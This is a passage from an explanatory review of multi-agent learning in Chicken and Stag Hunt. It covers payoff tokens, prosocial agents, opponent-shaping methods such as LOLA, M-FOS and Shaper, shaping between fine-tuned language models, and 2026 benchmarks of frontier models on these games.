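*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compared tokens, gifts and messages in repeated Chicken and Stag Hunt. The agents were Q-learners that used small simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks and saw both players' previous actions. Each method had 15 training runs.

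| Method | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, counting expected future reward | Nearly always hunted together | High joint reward, mostly two doves |
| Tokens, compared with average reward | Stopped improving midway | Moderate cooperation |
| Gifts that cost the giver | Did not learn to answer hunting with hunting | Little cooperation, very unequal rewards |
| Gifts from a free budget | Partial success | Little cooperation, some improvement late in training |
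| Two-bit messages with no effect on reward | Partial success | Little cooperation, very unequal rewards |

Very unequal rewards in Chicken suggest that one agent had become the hawk and the other the dove, as theory predicts for agents that learn separately. Messages probably helped more in Stag Hunt because both agents do best when they hunt the stag together. In Chicken, each does best when the other yields, and sending a message does not change that because it does not affect the rewards.

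The quantum circuits probably do not explain why the agents cooperated. In a larger apple-gathering game, every circuit that Kölle and colleagues tried did worse than an ordinary neural network.

The size of the tokens matters too. In the Chicken example above, a token worth t gives two doves 3 + 2t each and a hawk facing a dove 4 − t, so t must be more than 1/3 to remove the greed. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, the token would have to be ten times larger too. Altmann and colleagues saw this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins and can harm each other by taking the wrong ones. A token of 1 worked with the usual rewards but failed when they scaled the rewards down, and tokens that were too large also failed.

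Cooperation was highest when both agents used the same suitable token value, and declined as their values moved apart. Altmann and colleagues therefore let agents adjust their tokens during training and agree on a common value without revealing their own estimates. In the matrix games of Kölle and colleagues, the agreed value settled at about 0.7.

### Two designers

Tokens work only if both agents follow the protocol. A designer can make an agent prosocial without the other designer's consent, but whether that is wise depends on the game. Suppose two designers each choose between a selfish agent and one with α = 1/2, and the agents then learn separately from random starting points. With Leibo and colleagues' matrices, the average payoffs are as follows.

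| First agent, second agent | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prosocial, selfish | 4, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Prosocial, prosocial | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

In Stag Hunt, a designer never loses by choosing a prosocial agent, and gains 1.5 if the other agent is selfish. In Chicken, the designers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a prosocial agent, a selfish agent earns 4 and a prosocial one earns 3. Against a selfish agent, a selfish agent earns 2.5 and a prosocial one earns 1. Each designer therefore prefers a selfish agent, although both designers would do better if both chose prosocial agents.

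## Agents that influence how their partner learns

A designer can also train an agent to influence what its partner learns, without changing any rewards. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, even in games like Stag Hunt where both players get their highest reward from the same outcome. An ordinary learner treats its partner's current policy as fixed and moves towards whatever earns the most reward against it. A shaping learner also accounts for how its own behaviour will change the partner's next update.

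### One update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, a step of size δ in the direction that raises its own payoff. A LOLA agent predicts that its partner will take an ordinary step of its own, η∇₂V₂, and aims for a high payoff after that step. Its update is

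$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2.$$

- ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary update.
- ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's payoff changes when the partner's parameters change.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own parameters alter the direction of the partner's next step.

The product of the last two moves the agent towards behaviour that makes the partner's next learning step more profitable for the agent. The full derivation has one more term, which adjusts for the partner's policy after that step. Foerster and colleagues left it out to concentrate on influence.

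The formula simplifies when the game lasts a single round and each agent adjusts only its probability of cooperating (x for the agent, y for its partner). With the matrices of Leibo and colleagues, its three parts are as follows.

| Part of the update | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slope | 1 − 2y | 2y − 1 |
| Agent's gain when the partner cooperates more | 4 − 2x | 2 + 2x |
| Effect of the agent's cooperation on the partner's slope | −2 | +2 |

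In both games, the agent gains when its partner cooperates more. To encourage this, the agent has to cooperate less in Chicken and more in Stag Hunt, because a partner becomes more willing to yield when the agent yields less, but more willing to hunt stag when the agent hunts it more.

Suppose x is 0.5, y is 0.3 and η is 0.2. In Stag Hunt the ordinary slope is −0.4, towards hare, but shaping adds 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent moves towards stag. In Chicken the ordinary slope is 0.4, towards dove, but shaping subtracts 1.2, so the agent moves towards hawk. If η is above 1/4, shaping outweighs the ordinary slope for all values of x and y. A LOLA agent with an ordinary partner then always ends up as the hawk in Chicken, where it gets 4 and its partner gets 1. In Stag Hunt both always end up hunting stag and get 4 each.

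Real agents usually adjust log-odds instead of probabilities, so a partner that is nearly certain of one action learns in tiny steps, which leaves less learning to influence. Relative to the ordinary term, the shaping term is over 600 times weaker when the partner hunts stag 1% of the time than when it hunts stag half the time.

That may be one reason why LOLA can fail in Stag Hunt. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version where a lone stag hunter gets −10. They found that LOLA agents tended to settle on hare, where each gets 1 instead of the 4 they would get by hunting stag together. Their own method also learns how much weight each agent puts on its partner's payoff, much like the prosocial rewards described earlier. However, it needs the partner's gradients, which a designer would rarely have.

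### A whole learning run as one game

LOLA looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats the partner's entire learning run as one long game.

1. The two agents play an episode of the underlying game.
2. The partner updates its policy in its usual way.
3. The shaper looks at both policies and chooses the one it will play next.
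4. After 100 such episodes, training adjusts how the shaper makes these choices, so as to raise its total reward over the whole run.

The shaper can therefore learn to accept losses early in the run for later gains. In Stag Hunt, suppose the partner joins the hunt only after the shaper has hunted stag alone for k episodes. With the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues, the shaper gets 0 in each of those k episodes and 4 in each of the rest, instead of 1 throughout. Its total payoff is higher this way whenever k is below 75. M-FOS also needs no formula for how the partner learns, because it observes the results of the partner's updates.

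Lu and colleagues tested repeated Chicken, with R = 0, S = −1, T = 1 and P = −100, but not Stag Hunt. The scores are averages per round.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Ordinary | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS | Ordinary | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |
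| M-FOS, random first policy | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS, learned first policy | LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Against ordinary learners, LOLA and M-FOS both earned close to the maximum payoff, which an agent gets by going straight while its partner swerves. When they played each other, the result depended on which committed to going straight first. LOLA goes straight with high probability after a single update, so an M-FOS agent that started with a random policy had to swerve. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it earned more than LOLA.

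### When both agents shape

Two LOLA agents playing Chicken scored −85.96, which means that they crashed in about 86% of rounds, since the other outcomes average 0 or close to it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) had already traced a similar failure in another game to the assumption that the partner will adapt. As *COLA* (2022) points out, LOLA's model of its partner is inconsistent unless the partner is an ordinary learner. In Chicken, each agent goes straight because it expects the other to respond by swerving.

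Under the single-round formula, two LOLA agents also both end up playing hawk from every starting point if η is above 1/4, and each gets 0. In Stag Hunt they misjudge each other in the same way, but the mistake does no harm because it leads both to hunt the stag.

*Stable Opponent Shaping* proposes SOS, a correction that weakens the shaping term whenever that term would reverse the direction the agent would take if it only anticipated its partner's step. For agents that each adjust a single probability, this prevents the drift to mutual hawk. But it also prevents an agent from moving towards stag while hare still looks better, and Qiao and colleagues found that SOS agents tended to end at hare too.

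Two M-FOS agents avoided disaster with the help of a training schedule. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with another M-FOS agent. The score of −0.01 doesn't show what the agents learned to do. In this matrix 2R equals T + S, so two doves, a pair that takes turns and a pair with fixed roles all average 0 across the two players.

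*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studies agents that shape each other's learning and can also predict each other's actions. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they reliably learned to cooperate. In Chicken, one agent could steer the other towards the equilibrium it preferred, but when both tried, both could end up going straight. Hutter also found that letting designers choose the agents' learning methods made a good outcome easier to reach in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken.

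According to the scores Lu and colleagues report, two designers choosing between LOLA and an ordinary learner would be playing another game of Chicken. If "cooperate" means choosing the ordinary learner, their payoffs are R = 0, S = −0.97, T = 0.94 and P = −85.96. M-FOS changes the designers' game because it is the better choice against both an ordinary learner and another M-FOS agent. This holds only if the two M-FOS agents have trained together. Two that had each learned to win against ordinary partners might well crash, like the hawks from separate runs described earlier.

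Larger groups make shaping harder. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested groups of three to five agents. In Snowdrift, a relative of Chicken in which one player has to clear a road for everyone, shapers left the work to ordinary learners, and adding shapers raised the group's total reward. In their Stag Hunt, shapers struggled with more than three players.

That game differs from the Stag Hunt described so far because players who stay at home share the meat. With three players, each gets 3 if all hunt. If one stays at home, it gets 4 and the two hunters get 1 each. Players may therefore defect out of greed as well as fear. When two shapers played with one ordinary learner, one shaper hunted and the other stayed at home, which is what the payoffs favour. The poor results in larger groups are therefore weak evidence about a Stag Hunt in which nobody gains by leaving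 the hunt.

### Shaping on a map

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) introduces Shaper, which simplifies M-FOS into a single network with a memory that lasts through the partner's whole learning run. They tested Shaper on Melting Pot-style gridworlds where agents collect coins.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, two ordinary learners earned 5.56 each per episode, while a Shaper agent earned 22.44 and its ordinary partner 21.49. To test whether experience alone explained the gains, Khan and colleagues also paired new learners with a fully trained ordinary agent that no longer changed. Those pairs earned 6.33 and 6.96.

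Shaper influenced what its partner learned by changing which coins were available. Early in the partner's training, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. This left the partner with "cooperate" coins, which earned it some reward, and it learned to collect more of them. Both agents later carried far more "cooperate" coins than ordinary pairs did.

Shaping can therefore work in games played on a map, but Khan and colleagues did not test Chicken or Stag Hunt in that form. In Chicken the same tactic should work well for a shaper, since taking the hawk items leaves its partner with dove items. In Stag Hunt it would backfire, because a shaper that took the hare items would play hare when the two agents met, and its partner would learn that playing stag earns no reward.

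Khan and colleagues also paired Shaper agents with each other after training them only with ordinary learners. They earned 16.48 each, less than with an ordinary partner but about three times what two ordinary learners earned. A clash between two shapers reduces their payoffs much less in that game than in Chicken.

### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested language models on both games. Every player was a copy of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, trained with PPO by changing only a small set of added weights. The prompt gave the rules, the payoffs and the result of the last round, and the model replied with one token, such as "S" for swerve or "G" for go straight. Any reply that was not a valid move brought a penalty.

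Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five copies of the game running in parallel. An ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of a trial, to raise its total reward over all five episodes. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in the trial, so it could detect the effects of its partner's updates without access to the partner's weights.

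| Game | R, S, T, P | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2, 1, 3, −5 | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, every pair of ordinary learners split into a hawk and a dove, and either player could become the hawk. When one player was a shaper, it became the hawk every time. In Stag Hunt, nine of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare although p* is 1/2, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag.

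The shaper's result in Chicken did not depend on having a partner that usually swerved at first. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the words for the two actions so that the partner began by swerving about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper still earned at least 2.95. They also gave an ordinary learner a running count of outcomes within each episode. This learner became the hawk in 80% of runs, but it became the dove in every run when they changed the partner's action words, so the count alone did not determine which agent became the hawk.

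It is less clear how much the shaper needed to learn about its partner's learning. An agent that always went straight would also teach an ordinary learner to swerve, and would earn close to 3. An agent that always hunted stag should also teach its partner to hunt stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test such fixed players. In Chicken, their shaper also learned at a tenth of its partner's rate. A slow ordinary learner might often win too, because its partner would adapt first, and with these payoffs swerving is the best reply to anyone who goes straight more than one time in seven. Slowness can't explain the result in Stag Hunt, where a slow learner that began by hunting hare would keep its partner hunting hare.

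### How newer models play

Gemma-2-2b-it was small even by 2024 standards, when it was released, so these results show how training can change a weak model. Studies from 2026 tested much stronger models without training them on the games.

*GT-HarmBench* (February 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple games. Both players cooperated in 77% of Chicken scenarios but only 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas, which fits the theory that players yield more often when a crash would be worse. The models still failed to coordinate in some Stag Hunt scenarios.

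In August 2026, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* paired models with copies of themselves and compared their results with a Nash equilibrium benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat it in nearly every two-player game. Among smaller open models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in Stag Hunt and a related game, while scores in Chicken ranged from −0.21 to 0.76, with most near zero. A model's good score in Chicken against a copy of itself doesn't show how it would play against a partner that never yields or one it could exploit.

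*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against fixed strategies in 38 games, including Chicken and Stag Hunt. It found that the models were alike in competitive play but differed in how much they cooperated. Each frontier model played each strategy only once per game, so the evidence for any single game is limited.

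*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored models separately on what they did, how they reasoned and what they wrote to each other. In Stag Hunt, GPT-5 pro scored 93 for behaviour, 96 for reasoning and 76 for communication, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92, 90 and 94. These are composite scores, not rates of cooperation. The gap in communication could matter most in Stag Hunt, where a clear message may be enough to persuade a doubtful partner to cooperate.

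None of these four studies updated the models' weights between games, so they can't show whether a strong model would shape a partner that is still learning, or could itself be shaped.

### Exploitation or help

Critics can fairly describe shaping in Chicken as exploitation. In the experiment of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaper earned 0.98 more per round than ordinary learners average, and its partner earned 0.99 less. Ordinary learners also end up as one hawk and one dove, so a defender could reply that the shaper only decides who gets which role. But a shaper that meets many partners would win every time, whereas ordinary learners win about half the time, so the inequality would become permanent instead of depending on luck.

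In Stag Hunt the same method raised both players' payoffs by 2.66 without altering the shaper's reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma falls between the two. Shaper held its partner below the payoff for mutual defection in the repeated matrix game, but nearly quadrupled its partner's reward on the map. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits ordinary learners it trains against, but that two M-FOS agents trained together learn to reciprocate.

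The method itself is therefore neither generous nor exploitative, and a designer who wants it only to help the partner has to restrict which games the agent uses it in. For a known Stag Hunt, simpler tools such as a prosocial reward or an agent that always hunts stag are less risky. Shaping is more useful when the designer doesn't know the game in advance, but then the game may turn out to be Chicken.

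A partner can protect itself from influence by not learning from the encounter. In Chicken, it can do this by committing to hawk. In Stag Hunt, an agent that always plays hare is just as hard to influence, but it prevents both players from getting the stag.
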